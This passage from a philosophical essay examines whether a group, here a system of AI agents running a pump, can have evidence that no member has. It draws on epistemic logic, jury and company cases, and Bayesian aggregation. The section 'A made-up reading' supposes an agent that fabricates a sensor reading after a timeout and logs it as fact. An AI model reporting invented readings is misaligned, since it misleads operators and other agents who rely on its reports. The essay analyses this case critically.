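*Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) uses a version of this remedy to define what a group of planning agents believes. The method merges only the agents' observations, because merging their views of the world could produce conflicting beliefs. If the group can't currently see something, the method infers its value from the last time a member saw it. If A saw the valve closed at 10:00 and D saw it open at 10:20, the observations don't conflict, and the group believes at 10:25 that the valve is open. This works because observations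 in that setting always match the real state of the world, unlike a broken sensor's readings.

One can also keep contradictory evidence in the pool and still draw conclusions from it. Van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit (2013), in *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures*, model an agent whose sources may be unreliable and may contradict one another. They represent each piece of evidence as a set of possible situations, which includes the actual one if the source is right. They call a collection of evidence a scenario if it is consistent but adding any other piece would make it inconsistent. The agent believes whatever all its scenarios support.

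The model describes one agent with several sources, but we can treat the pump system as the agent and its components as the sources. If A's sensor reads "closed" and D's reads "open", there are two scenarios, one with the valve closed and one with it open. Both include B's rule and C's fact that the pump is running. Only the closed-valve scenario supports the conclusion that the pipe is over its limit, so the system doesn't believe that conclusion. It still believes that the pump is running, so the contradiction affects only conclusions that depend on the valve's position.

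The pressure gauge does more harm. With its reading included, the method yields four scenarios, each of which leaves out one agent's proposition and entails that the proposition is false. The system therefore has no belief about the valve, the pump, the rule or the pipe. One faulty gauge can cancel everything A, B and C contributed, because the method treats all sources as equally good.

Van Benthem and colleagues also distinguish having evidence for a proposition from believing it. In their model, an agent has evidence for a proposition only if a single piece of its evidence entails that proposition. In the original pump system, without D, no single piece entails the conclusion about the pipe. The system still believes the conclusion, because its only scenario contains all three facts, which together entail it. This is a formal version of the gap between the support claim and the possession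 claim, since the combined evidence supports something that isn't itself among the evidence.

In *Graded Distributed Belief*, Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) give each belief a strength, so that sources don't all count equally, and add up the strengths across the group. They measure disagreement by how much strength the group must give up to become consistent. In their example, a committee agrees on the rule that a project deserves funding if and only if its idea is innovative and its team is good. Suppose Ann believes with strength 3 that the idea is innovative, and Cath believes with strength 1 that it isn't. Bob believes with strength 4 that the team is good, and John believes with strength 2 that it isn't. The committee can become consistent while giving up the least strength by dropping Cath's and John's beliefs, which have a total strength of 3. The remaining beliefs imply that the project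 deserves funding.

Adding strengths in this way assumes that the members are independent, as Lorini and Rozplokhas acknowledge. If five copies of agent A read the same sensor, their combined belief that the valve is closed is five times as strong as A's alone, even though it is based on only one reading.

### A made-up reading

Language models sometimes state things they have no source for. Suppose the valve is open, but agent A's request to the valve sensor times out and A writes in the log that the valve has been closed since 10:00. Two other agents copy this line into their summaries. A collector reads the summaries along with B's and C's facts, concludes that the pipe is over its limit and stops the pump.

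Reasoning from consistent subsets doesn't help, because nothing in the pool contradicts the made-up line. If D then reports that the valve is open, the system will suspend judgement, which is an improvement. But if the system adds up the strengths of the beliefs on each side, it will count three agents' beliefs for the false claim and only D's against it.

On E=K, neither A nor any agent that relied on it knows that the valve is closed, so that claim was never part of the pool. The two remaining facts don't entail anything about the pipe. This seems to be the right account of what went wrong, but the collector couldn't have used it at the time because it couldn't tell the made-up line from the others.

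Requiring only truth is weaker than requiring knowledge. If the valve happened to be closed, A's line would be true by luck and would meet the truth requirement, but E=K would still exclude it because A guessed and didn't know.

The more cautious entry "The sensor reads closed" would also be false, because the sensor returned no reading. The collector can safely record that A *wrote* that the valve is closed, but this is evidence about the valve only to the extent that A's reports are reliable. It would be better for the surrounding software, rather than the model, to copy the sensor's output into the log. The collector would then find an error message where the reading should be, which would be a defeater for A's claim.

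### What no member can rule out

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, precisely defines what a group's members know between them, which it calls distributed knowledge. An agent knows *p* if *p* is true in every possible situation, or world, that the agent can't rule out. A group has distributed knowledge of *p* if *p* is true in every world that none of its members can rule out.

The notation *w* ∼ᵢ *v* means that agent *i* can't tell world *w* from world *v*. A group has distributed knowledge of *p* at *w* if and only if *p* is true at every *v* such that *w* ∼ᵢ *v* for every member *i*. These worlds form the intersection of the members' sets of open possibilities.

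The pump case involves three claims: the valve has been closed since 10:00, B's rule holds, and the pump has been running since 9:00. Each could be true or false, so there are eight combinations. Each agent knows that one of the claims is true and can rule out the four combinations in which it is false. Together, the agents rule out every combination except the one in which all three claims are true, and in that one the pipe must be over its limit. So the agents have distributed knowledge that the pipe is over its limit, although none of them knows this individually.

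In *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed*, van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer give an example with the same structure, in which three computer scientists have each proved one of the three lemmas that a famous theorem needs. They also describe an older picture of distributed knowledge as the knowledge of a "wise man", in effect a collector, to whom all the agents report.

Distributed knowledge is factive because individual knowledge is. An agent that knows only truths never rules out the actual world, so the actual world is among the worlds that every member leaves open, which form the intersection. Whatever is true throughout the intersection is therefore true in the actual world. This argument fails for belief. An agent with a false belief has ruled out the actual world, and if A and D disagree about the valve, there may be no world that both leave open. Every proposition is then trivially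 true in all remaining worlds, since no worlds remain, and this is how the contradictory pool problem appears in this framework.

The pooled evidence contains only the agents' three facts, whereas their distributed knowledge also contains everything those facts entail, including the conclusion about the pipe. If distributed knowledge counted as the system's knowledge, E=K would make that conclusion part of the system's evidence, and the possession claim would be true. But the definition doesn't require the agents to be connected, to form a group in any ordinary sense or to believe the conclusion, so three strangers on three continents can have distributed knowledge. It is therefore safer to treat distributed knowledge as what the members' information implies, and to require a further argument before saying that the group knows it.

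### Learning something true and knowing less

A larger group always has at least as much distributed knowledge as any smaller group within it, because adding a member may rule out more possible worlds but can't bring any back. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and ordinary knowledge doesn't seem to have it.

Suppose A knows from a working sensor that the valve is closed. A maintenance agent knows that the service log lists A's sensor as faulty, but the sensor is listed only because a technician typed the wrong serial number. If the maintenance agent tells A about the entry, A has good reason to distrust its reading. On most accounts, A then no longer knows that the valve is closed, even though what it learned about the log is true. Such an entry is called a misleading defeater.

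In the logic, A would lose nothing, because its reading has ruled out every world in which the valve is open, and learning about the log can't restore any of them. That is reasonable for knowledge that amounts to certainty, but few people think everything we know is certain in this sense.

Pooled evidence combined with E=K has a similar problem. Before the agents talk, A knows that the valve is closed and the maintenance agent knows about the log entry, so the pool contains both propositions. (If the sensor were faulty, A wouldn't have known that the valve was closed.) The pool entails that the valve is closed, whatever the log lists, because that proposition is in the pool. But a single agent that had the reading and knew about the log entry wouldn't know that the valve was closed, so this wouldn't be part of its evidence. The pool therefore contains a combination of propositions that probably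 no single agent could have as evidence.

One could reply that A still knows the valve is closed after hearing about the log, even if it would be unreasonable for A to keep believing this. Sharing the information would then not destroy any knowledge. But the system would still have to decide whether to act on a reading it has good reason to distrust, and E=K alone wouldn't explain why it should hesitate.

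Baltag and colleagues have developed a logic in which sharing evidence can destroy knowledge. In this logic, an agent knows a claim if it has true evidence for the claim that none of its other evidence contradicts. Their example is a trial in which Charles is accused of murdering his wife, Daisy. Alice, the jury foreperson, and Bob, the detective, each have one true and one false piece of evidence.

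| | True evidence | False evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Charles asked colleagues about collecting life insurance days before Daisy died, which shows intent | A friend lied that he was watching television with Charles at the time |
| Bob | A drunk witness saw Charles commit the murder | Charles forged old love letters to suggest that he had no intent to kill |

Baltag and colleagues stipulate that either the intent or the act is enough to make Charles guilty. The false alibi doesn't contradict Alice's evidence of intent, so she knows that he is guilty. The forged letters don't contradict Bob's witness, so Bob knows it too. But if they share everything, the letters count against Alice's evidence, and the alibi counts against Bob's witness. Part of their evidence is now consistent with the alibi and the letters both being genuine and Charles being innocent, so neither Alice nor Bob is still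 justified in believing that he is guilty.

Like the museum guards, Alice and Bob each have a justified belief that their combined evidence undermines. In Alice and Bob's case the undermining evidence is false, whereas in the maintenance case every proposition that the agents share is true. So a group might lose knowledge by sharing evidence even if all of that evidence is true.

Some logicians have treated the loss of monotonicity as a fault to repair. Baltag and colleagues describe a proposal by Fernández that combines only the evidence that supports each member's own knowledge and leaves out evidence that the member's other evidence contradicts. Alice and Bob would then still know, as a group, that Charles is guilty. Baltag and colleagues object that real agents can't sort their evidence in this way, and that the best they can do is share all their evidence, or all their beliefs, and see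 what remains. They call the failure of monotonicity "a feature, not a bug", and define a group's knowledge as exactly what each member would know after everyone shared all their evidence.

A weaker form of monotonicity holds in their logic. If a member knows something and the group's combined evidence still justifies believing it, the group knows it too. Their logic seems to model an agent pipeline better than distributed knowledge does, because agents pass on bad messages along with good ones.

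### Facts that sharing makes false

Distributed knowledge isn't always something the members could come to know by talking to one another, though people often describe it that way. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) shows that this description is wrong even if we ignore misleading evidence and assume that knowledge is certain. One counterexample is the proposition "the valve is closed and B doesn't know it".

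Suppose A knows that the valve is closed and B doesn't. The two agents then have distributed knowledge of the proposition "the valve is closed and B doesn't know it", because it is true in every world that neither agent can rule out. The valve is closed in all of these worlds because A has ruled out the worlds where it is open. B doesn't know this in any of them because it has the same information as in the actual world. But A and B can never both know the proposition. If A tells B that the valve is closed, the proposition becomes false because B now knows.

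Distributed knowledge concerns the situation before anyone speaks. Ågotnes and Wáng therefore introduce a separate operation, called resolution, for what is true after the members have shared all their information. Resolution replaces each member's set of open possibilities with the intersection of all the members' sets, then evaluates propositions in the changed situation. The valve stays closed however much the agents talk, but talking can change what they know. The two notions can therefore differ on propositions about the agents' knowledge.

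An outside collector that reads all the agents' logs and tells them nothing *can* know that the valve is closed and that B doesn't know it. Ågotnes and Wáng suggest that one sensible way to interpret distributed knowledge is as what such a collector could know. On that interpretation, the pump agents' distributed knowledge can include things that would stop being true as soon as the collector told the agents.

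Ågotnes and Wáng assume that everyone outside the group knows the sharing has happened, as when colleagues see others go into a meeting. *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026) drops this assumption. In its example, Anne knows *p*, Bill knows that *p* implies *q*, and they share what they know. If Cath sees this happen, she learns that both now know *q*. If she doesn't, she still thinks Anne may not know *q*. If Anne later shares her knowledge with Cath, Bill won't know what Cath has learned.

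In many agent pipelines, agents send each other messages that the rest don't see. If A privately tells B about the valve, C may go on planning as though B still needed to be told. The message doesn't change the pooled facts about the valve and pump, but it can make any record of which agent knows what out of date without anyone noticing.

### More than the agents can say

A group can also have distributed knowledge that its members could not work out by telling each other what they know. Suppose the pump has a control panel with two lights, and the valve is closed exactly when the lights match. Agent 1 sees only the left light, and agent 2 sees only the right one. Let *p* be the proposition that the valve is closed.

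| World | Left light | Right light | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | On | On | True |
| w2 | Off | Off | True |
| v1 | On | Off | False |
| v2 | Off | On | False |

Agent 1 can't tell w1 from v1, because the left light is on in both, and it can't tell w2 from v2. Agent 2 can't tell w1 from v2, because the right light is on in both, and it can't tell w2 from v1. If the actual world is w1, agent 1 can't rule out w1 or v1, and agent 2 can't rule out w1 or v2. The only world that neither can rule out is w1, where *p* is true, so the two agents have distributed knowledge that the valve is closed.

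Now suppose the agents have words only for the valve and for what each of them knows, not for the lights. In all four worlds, each agent considers two worlds possible, one where *p* is true and one where it is false. So neither agent knows whether *p*, each knows that the other doesn't know, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. These sentences are true in every world in the table, so the agents can't rule out any world by exchanging them.

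More generally, no sentence in this restricted language can be true in w1 and false in w2, or true in v1 and false in v2, because the agents are ignorant in the same way in every world and such a sentence can only distinguish worlds by whether *p* is true. Anything agent 1 knows in w1 is also true in v1, since agent 1 can't rule out v1. Anything agent 2 knows in w1 is true in v2, and therefore, if the language can express it, in v1 as well. So everything that either agent knows and can express is true in v1, where the valve is open, and their combined statements can't establish that it is closed.

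Van der Hoek and colleagues published a counterexample of this kind with six worlds, and they credit Mark Ryan with pointing out that two are unnecessary. They used it against what they call the principle of full communication, which holds that a group's distributed knowledge always follows from what its members individually know. They argue that distributed knowledge may be of little use if the members can't combine what they know to reach it.

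They also show that the principle holds whenever there are finitely many worlds and, for any two of them, some sentence in the language is true in one and false in the other. Each agent can then describe exactly which worlds it has ruled out, and the others can rule them out too. In the example, it is enough to add the sentences "the left light is on" and "the right light is on" to the language. Each agent reports that its light is on, and both can conclude that the valve is closed.

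In *Bisimulation and Distributed Knowledge Revisited*, Roelofsen (2005) argues that we need more than one definition of distributed knowledge. If the agents can communicate only in the language we use to describe their knowledge, their distributed knowledge should include only what follows from the sentences they know. If they can communicate every distinction they can make, the standard definition is right. On this view, whether the two agents have distributed knowledge that the valve is closed depends on what they can tell each other.

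AI agents may be unable to combine their evidence because of how their messages are designed, even when the link between them works perfectly. Suppose an engineer gives two agents a message form whose only field is for the valve, with the options "closed", "open" and "unknown". Both agents will correctly enter "unknown" however many messages they exchange, although adding a field for the light would let them work out the valve's state.

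### True evidence and true conclusions

True evidence guarantees a true conclusion only if the evidence entails the conclusion. The pump agents' facts do entail that the pipe is over its limit, because B's rule has no exceptions. But suppose the rule were that the pipe *nearly always* exceeds its limit when the valve has been closed for twenty minutes with the pump running. Then all three facts could be true while the pipe was under its limit, perhaps because a safety valve had opened. The system would still have been justified in stopping the pump, and discovering the mistake would give it no reason to think any of its evidence was false. On E=K, however, the conclusion would never have become part of the system's evidence, because it was false.

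A true conclusion can also come from false premises. When A makes up its reading, the valve is open, but a blockage further along might still have put the pipe over its limit. The collector's conclusion would then be true, and the pump would stop when it should, even though the system had no good evidence about the pipe. So an engineer who wants to know whether the system had evidence has to check where the reading came from as well as whether the pump stopped at the right time.

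## Can a group have evidence that is not a sum of its members' evidence?

Pooled and shared accounts build a group's evidence out of its members' evidence, whereas non-summative accounts start from the group's own attitudes. The main argument for a non-summative account has two premises. The first, the doxastic constraint, is that a proposition is part of a subject's evidence only if the subject has the right attitude to it. The second is that whether a group has the right attitude to a proposition is not determined by whether its members have it.

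A group's evidence is therefore not a function of its members' evidence. The group's attitudes determine its evidence, just as each member's attitudes determine that member's evidence. So if the group's attitudes can differ from its members' attitudes, its evidence can also differ from theirs.

Brian Hedden's version of the argument, as Brown reports it, combines E=K with the claim that what a group knows is not a function of what its members know. Anyone who thinks evidence can be false will reject E=K, but Brown points out that the argument works just as well with justified belief in place of knowledge. The argument depends mainly on the claim about how a group's attitudes relate to its members' attitudes, since E=K alone is compatible with shared evidence.

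### The same jurors in two courts

Kallestrup's *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (2022) tests the claim about attitudes with two cases. In one, a criminal jury has a police report, camera footage and eyewitness testimony, all indicating that the defendant hit someone with a van. Every juror has also heard from a usually reliable source that the defendant was at home. The source is wrong this time, and the judge excludes the statement as hearsay. Kallestrup holds that the jury knows the defendant is guilty although no juror does, because the hearsay defeats each juror's own belief.

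The victim then sues for damages in a civil court. The same jurors receive the same evidence, but the civil judge admits the hearsay, so neither the jury nor any juror knows that the defendant did it. If Kallestrup is right about both cases, two groups with the same members and the same individual evidence can differ in what they know. On E=K, the defendant's guilt is part of the criminal jury's evidence but not of any juror's.

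Lackey objects that courts exclude hearsay for procedural reasons, since the other side can't cross-examine the source. The rule limits the verdicts a jury may return, but the hearsay may still be a good guide to the truth. Kallestrup replies that a criminal court can form beliefs only in its legal role, and following the rule is part of that role. This explains why the jury must ignore the hearsay, but it doesn't really explain why ignoring it would give the jury knowledge. Similarly, if an engineer barred the pump system from reading maintenance reports, few people would conclude that the system now knew more about the valve.

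### What plays the part of a belief

Functionalism, which Brown favours, gives another reason to accept the claim about attitudes. On this view, a state is a belief because of what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. For example, signs of rain tend to cause the belief that it is raining, and that belief tends to cause people who want dry washing to bring it in. It doesn't matter what the state is made of, so a group could have a belief without any particular number of members sharing it. *Group Evidence, Group Belief, and Group Responsibility Transmission* (Simion, Kelp and Pettigrove, 2024) describes Brown's resulting view that a group's evidence consists of the facts to which it has a respectable attitude, which must be at least something like knowledge or justified belief.

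The direct trigger can only stop the pump, which is too little for it to have a belief about the pipe. But we can extend it so that the flags control several separate circuits. One stops the pump, another opens a relief valve, another alerts the engineer, and another lowers A's flag if there is a report that the valve sensor is faulty. Each circuit can do only one thing, so none meets the earlier standard for representing the conclusion, which requires a component to be able to reason from it to other things. But the whole system now does roughly what an operator would do if she believed that the pipe was over its limit.

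A functionalist therefore has some reason to say that the system believes this and no component does. The weakness in this argument is that an engineer has fixed all the system's responses in advance, whereas an operator's belief could combine with any number of her other beliefs and aims, such as her belief that a school stands downhill from the pipe.

Interpretationism, a related theory, gives less support to the idea that the circuits have beliefs. It holds that something has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour better by treating it as a rational agent than by looking at its design. Saying that a toaster wants to make toast doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from knowing what toasters are for. Treating the circuits as believers doesn't help either, because we can predict everything they will do from their wiring diagram. With language-model agents that discuss which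 valve to open, treating each agent as a believer may help us predict what it will do. Whether treating the whole system as a believer helps any further is an empirical question.

In *Group Belief for a Reason* (2022), Brown describes a company whose production process is safe only if a complicated condition holds. Different employees enter different parts of the information, and an automatic system combines them. Brown says the company can then know that the condition holds even though no employee does. The example works for a company because the automatic system isn't one of its members. In an AI pipeline, that system would be a component. If it knows that the condition holds, a component has the knowledge, and if it doesn't, we need some other reason to think that the pipeline knows.

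Kallestrup's example of a research team, which he takes from Alexander Bird, has the same difficulty. A physicist shows that *p*, and a mathematician proves that if *p* then *q*, but neither hears from the other. An assistant has instructions to publish a finished paper announcing *q* once both results arrive. Kallestrup concludes that the team knows *q* although neither researcher does, and adds that the assistant deliberately infers *q* from the two results. But an assistant who draws that inference is a collector, and it is hard to see why he doesn't know *q* himself. If he only checks that two envelopes have arrived, he is more like the direct trigger.

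Even when a group and its members believe the same thing, they may have different reasons. Brown imagines a company whose managers all believe, because of test results, that it isn't polluting the local river. The company believes this too, but because cleaning up would be expensive. We could detect the difference by asking what would happen if the tests showed pollution. The managers would change their minds, but the company would still believe it wasn't polluting. Engineers can run the same sort of check on an AI system by changing one input at a time and seeing whether the system's conclusion changes.

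### A conclusion that every model rejects

Christian List and Philip Pettit use the discursive dilemma to argue that groups can have beliefs none of their members have. The dilemma can arise with only three voters. Suppose three models in an ensemble each judge the three claims in the pump example, and each model accepts the conclusion about the pipe only if it accepts all three claims.

| | Valve closed since 10:00 | B's rule holds | Pump running since 9:00 | All three hold |
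|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the three claims while a majority rejects their conjunction. A system that adopted every majority verdict would therefore contradict itself. List and Pettit suggest voting only on the separate claims and deriving the conclusion from the results. The system would then accept that all three claims hold and conclude that the pipe is over its limit, although every model rejects the conjunction.

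This shows that a group can have a belief that no member has, but it doesn't yet show that a group can have evidence that no member has. Suppose the three claims are true and each "yes" is a case of knowledge. Each claim is then evidence that most of the models have, so even the shared account gives the group evidence that entails the conclusion. As in the case of the detectives, a summative account of evidence can explain this. On E=K, the conclusion itself becomes the group's evidence only if deriving it from the votes gives the group knowledge of it.

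The dilemma also shows that the claim about attitudes is ambiguous. We can't tell what the group believes about the conclusion just from what the models believe about it. But we can work out everything the group believes if we know all of the models' beliefs and which voting rule the system uses.

Kallestrup defends a position of this kind about knowledge. A group can know a proposition that no member knows, but all group knowledge depends on the members' states, what the members do with those states and how the members are related. This view is more modest than the phrase "non-summative" might suggest, and it fits the pump well. The agents have the same three facts in every variant, so if the system's evidence differs between the variants, the difference must come from how the agents are connected and what they do with the facts.

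### Evidence by agreement

On a joint acceptance account, a group has a reason when its members agree to treat it as the group's reason. Schwengerer's *An Anchored Joint Acceptance Account of Group Justification* traces the idea to Frederick Schmitt and Raul Hakli. The account easily handles the jury case, because the jurors agree to leave the hearsay out. It also handles the case of weather forecasters who settle on a collective forecast that none of them individually believes.

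Hakli prefers to speak of acceptance because he thinks groups can't have beliefs. He argues that beliefs typically arise automatically, as when someone sees that it is raining, whereas a group has to agree on its view. In *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology*, Simion, Carter and Kelp (2022) reply that people also form beliefs by careful inference, and that a government can know its budget will run out without anyone having agreed on it. The contrast is even less convincing for AI systems, which can update a shared state automatically.

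Lackey's main objection to joint acceptance accounts is that they would let groups choose their evidence. She imagines that all the decision-makers at the tobacco company Philip Morris know that smoking is dangerous. In one case they refuse, for financial reasons, to accept the danger as a reason for the company to print warnings. In another they jointly accept that the scientists who study smoking are liars, which gives the company a reason to distrust the research. On a simple joint acceptance account, the company is then justified in believing that no warnings are needed. Joint acceptance also conflicts with E=K, because a group can jointly accept something false.

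Schwengerer's "anchored" account keeps joint acceptance but limits how much justification it can provide. He compares how well the accepted evidence supports the belief with how well the evidence the group *should* have would support it, and takes the lower figure. If the figures are 0.8 and 0.6, the belief is justified to degree 0.6. A group should have a piece of evidence if that evidence is relevant to the group's social role and easily available. It is easily available if enough of the decision-making members have it or should have it, and their evidence is coherent when combined.

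Members count for more on their own subjects. In Schwengerer's example of six executives, the finance officer has a weight of 0.75 on financial matters and the other five have 0.05 each. If the finance officer and one colleague have a piece of financial information, its availability is 0.80, even though the other four lack it.

Suppose the pump agents add a reading to the shared record only if all of them approve it, and they leave out A's valve reading because stopping the pump would mean missing a production target. The remaining record may suggest that the pipe is fine. But A has most of the weight on questions about the valve, so its reading is easily available and the system should have it. Including it would make the evidence point the other way, so the system has little or no justification for letting the pump run.

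Schwengerer accepts the awkward consequence that Philip Morris doesn't have a reason to print warnings, although it should have one and is to blame for lacking it. On Lackey's view, the company has the reason and ignores it. The difference matters in the case of the unused link because, on the anchored account, evidence that a group should have can only lower its justification. The agents there have not accepted anything jointly, so on that account the system has no evidence about the pipe, even though *a*, *b* and *c* are all evidence it should have.

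Simion and colleagues treat a similar case differently. A jury takes a bribe and jointly accepts that *p* is false, although every juror justifiably believes *p*. On their view, the jury believes both *p* and not-*p*, because the jurors' beliefs contribute to one group belief and their acceptances to another. The belief based on the bribe isn't justified, because taking bribes isn't a way of producing knowledge. This view lets the original evidence keep its influence on the group, but it also implies that a group has contradictory beliefs whenever its members privately disagree with its official position.

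### Facts the group is in a position to know

Simion, Kelp and Pettigrove define group evidence without requiring the group to have an attitude to it. On their account, a group's evidence for *p* consists of facts that meet two conditions.

- The facts increase the probability of *p* for the group.
- The group is in a position to know them, because it is a type of group with the capacity to take in such facts and update on them, and that capacity has the function of producing knowledge.

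This "knowledge-first" account explains evidence in terms of knowledge. It counts only facts as evidence, so it rules out agent A's made-up reading. It is non-summative because it doesn't require any member to know the facts. But it doesn't rely on the argument at the start of this section, since a group may be in a position to know something without yet knowing or believing it. One can therefore reject the strict doxastic constraint and still deny that a group's evidence is a function of its members' evidence.

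Unlike pooling, this account can distinguish pump agents that have no link from those that have a link but haven't used it. The unlinked agents can't combine their facts, whereas the linked system may be in a position to know *a*, *b*, *c* and even the conclusion about the pipe.

But any of the linked agents could ask the others what they have read. If a subject is in a position to know whatever it could find out by asking, then A is in a position to know the conclusion too, and the system has nothing that A lacks. In *Group Belief for a Reason*, Brown notes that philosophers usually exclude what a subject could learn only by further investigation, such as asking someone. On this definition, A is not in a position to know that the pipe is over its limit, because it doesn't yet have B's rule or C's fact. The system is in a position to know it only if a message between agents counts as the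 system's own thinking rather than investigation. So the possession claim depends on whether we treat the agents as separate subjects who question one another or as parts of one subject.

The condition about function raises a different problem. For Simion and colleagues, a group's capacity has the function of producing knowledge only if it has done so in the past, this was beneficial, and the benefit helps explain why the group still exists. Hearts have the function of pumping blood for the same kind of reason. Simion and colleagues allow a function to pass down from ancestors, so a new copy of a successful pipeline might inherit one. But the first pipeline of its kind would have no such history, so it would have no evidence on its first day and might acquire some later without any change in how it worked, which is hard to accept.

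### One subject or many?

A person has evidence although their neurons have none to pool, so a whole can have evidence when its parts have none. If no single language model knows anything, the pump system might be like the person and its agents like the neurons. But the comparison doesn't show that the pump system has evidence, because a dish of unconnected neurons, which lacks the person's organisation, has none either.

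List and Pettit's conditions on group agency help specify what organisation is needed. According to Brown, they require a group agent to have purposes, form representations that respond fairly reliably to evidence, and act on its purposes in light of those representations. Its attitudes must also be reasonably consistent with one another. The conditions don't require the members to be human, and List has compared group agents with AI systems as two kinds of goal-directed agent that are not individual people.

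The unlinked pump agents fail the conditions because they don't represent or do anything as a system. The system with a collector comes closer to meeting them, but the collector may meet them alone. Lara Buchak and Pettit suggest treating the members of a group as channels through which the group receives evidence, just as a person receives evidence through her senses. We could likewise treat A, B and C as the collector's senses. The collector would then be the only subject with evidence about the pipe.

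Edwin Hutchins's 1995 study of ship navigation provides a case in which no one obviously collects the crew's evidence. Simion, Carter and Kelp use it to argue that a crew bringing a ship into port can know the ship's speed and direction although no sailor has considered the matter. The sailors haven't agreed on an answer either, because each is busy with a particular task. The case depends on nobody having combined the evidence, because if the navigator writes the speed in a log, at least one member of the crew knows it.

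Agent A also has parts, including the layers of its network and the software that fetches the valve reading. If A can know anything, it can have the evidence that the valve is closed, even though none of its layers does. So anyone who thinks a single agent can have evidence already accepts that a whole can have evidence its parts lack. The claim about groups is more surprising because the parts are supposed to be subjects with evidence of their own. A system of AI agents could be both a group of subjects and itself a subject, as many philosophers think a company is.

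We also can't identify such a subject just by listing its components. Kallestrup imagines a Library Committee and a Squash Club with the same seven student members. All seven know that the library is short of textbooks. The committee can act on this by asking for more, but the shortage is irrelevant to what the squash club does. Similarly, one set of agents might run both a pump and a billing system, and the valve reading would be evidence only for the system whose task it concerns.

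### Does the messenger belong to the group?

To say that no component has a piece of evidence, we have to know which things are components. Simion and colleagues illustrate this problem with a postal worker who delivers letters to a team of scientists. The scientists couldn't have reached their result without the letters, but the postal worker doesn't seem to be part of the group that knows the result. Simion and colleagues argue that Bird's account wrongly includes the postal worker, because it counts anyone whose social role contributes to the group's goal as a member.

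Orestis Palermos has a stricter requirement. Members must both give information to the system and receive information from it, and the exchange must help produce the belief. He illustrates this with a married couple, Rudy and Lulu, who are trying to remember where they bought a stuffed goose. Rudy recalls British Columbia, Lulu names two nearby towns, Rudy mentions fruit stands, and Lulu then remembers the answer, Peachland. The postal worker has no such exchange with the scientists.

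Under Palermos's requirement, the pump system with a collector is not a distributed knower if the agents send reports but receive nothing back. It might become one if the collector could ask A to check the valve again and A's new reading then affected what the collector asked next.

Simion and colleagues think the requirement excludes too many people. The head of a research team may know the result and tell nobody, but she still seems to be a member of the group that believes it. They suggest that Bird and Palermos both confuse forming a belief with having one. A person's eyes help her form beliefs but don't store them. Likewise, the couple find the answer together, but only Lulu knows it until she says it aloud.

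On their own account, a member of the believing group must belong to the social group and make a cognitive contribution. A full contributor believes or accepts the group's conclusion, or thinks it more likely than not. A partial contributor has the same kind of attitude toward something the group bases its conclusion on. A, B and C would be partial contributors to a group belief about the pipe, and a collector would be a full contributor.

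A program that forwards messages without processing their content is neither, like the postal worker. An agent that reads each message and writes a summary is harder to classify. If it accepts what it summarises, it is at least a partial contributor. An engineer could therefore add a member to the group by replacing a relay with a language model, even if every message arrived with the same content as before.

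Whether the possession claim is true can also depend on which agents count as members. Suppose the circuits give the pump system a belief about the pipe, and a monitoring agent has reached the same conclusion but told nobody. If the monitor belongs to the wider pump team, Simion and colleagues would count it as a full contributor, so a component would share the system's conclusion. Palermos would exclude the monitor because it exchanges no information with the rest. Two people could agree about everything the agents and circuits do and still disagree about whether the system has evidence that no component has.

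### Can individual knowledge explain these cases?

Deflationists hold that all group knowledge reduces to what individual members know. The collector is an easy case for them, since it knows that the pipe is over its limit and the other agents merely helped. Kallestrup rejects deflationism, but first works out its most defensible form. In this form, a group knows *p* if and only if a significant number of its decision-making members know, in their roles as members, both that *p* is true and that the others know it. A collector that alone decides what the system does could meet this condition.

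Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, makes the challenge more precise by distinguishing three ways in which knowledge can be social.

- *Socially facilitated knowledge.* An individual knows something mainly through her own abilities, with support from other people.
- *Socially extended knowledge.* Other people's information processing becomes part of an individual's own way of thinking, but the success is still largely to her credit.
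- *Distributed knowledge.* The success belongs to the group and not to any individual in it. (This is different from distributed knowledge in epistemic logic.)

The idea of extended knowledge comes from the case of Otto, a man with dementia who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. He always carries it, can easily look things up in it and normally trusts it. Some philosophers therefore count the notebook as part of his memory. A collector that constantly consulted A's log and trusted it automatically might have a similar relation to A, but the knowledge about the pipe would still be the collector's.

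Pritchard argues that anyone who claims a group has knowledge of its own must show why the case isn't one of the two kinds of individual knowledge, though he doesn't deny that groups can have such knowledge. Brown's company and Kallestrup's research team don't clearly meet this requirement, because in both cases something or someone combines the separate pieces of evidence.

The pump system with several circuits is harder for a deflationist to explain, because no single component combines the facts into a conclusion it can reason from. The deflationist can't credit the knowledge to any one component, so they would have to say that nothing knows the pipe is over its limit. On that view, the system is a well-designed safety device, like a thermostat that turns off the heating without knowing that the room is warm. A functionalist can reply by imagining more circuits that let the system respond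 to more kinds of information in more ways, and asking when the comparison with a thermostat stops being fair.

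## Does combining the components' answers combine their evidence?

When an ensemble combines its models' answers, it usually leaves out the information behind them. Combining the answers can give a very different result from combining the evidence, even when all the models agree.

Suppose three models are estimating whether a valve is closed. Each starts at even odds, which is a probability of 0.5, and then receives its own sensor reading. Each reading is four times as likely if the valve is closed as it would be if the valve were open. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each model multiplies its odds by four and arrives at 4 to 1, or 0.8. The average of the three answers is also 0.8. But someone who had all three readings would multiply the odds by four three times and reach 64 to 1, or about 0.985. (This assumes that the readings are independent given the valve's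 position. Once we know whether the valve is closed, one reading tells us nothing about the others.)

Now suppose all three models read the same sensor. There is only one reading, so 0.8 is the right answer for the group, and multiplying would count that reading three times. The models give the same answers as before, so a program that receives only the answers can't distinguish the two cases.

Dietrich (2008) points out in *Bayesian Group Belief* that the right answer also depends on the probabilities the models started with. In every row of this table, each of the three models gives a probability of 0.8.

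| Starting probability | What the models have | Probability given all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One reading that all three share | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | Three independent readings that favour "closed" | 0.985 |
| 0.8 | Three independent readings that favour neither side | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | Three independent readings that favour "open" | 0.44 |

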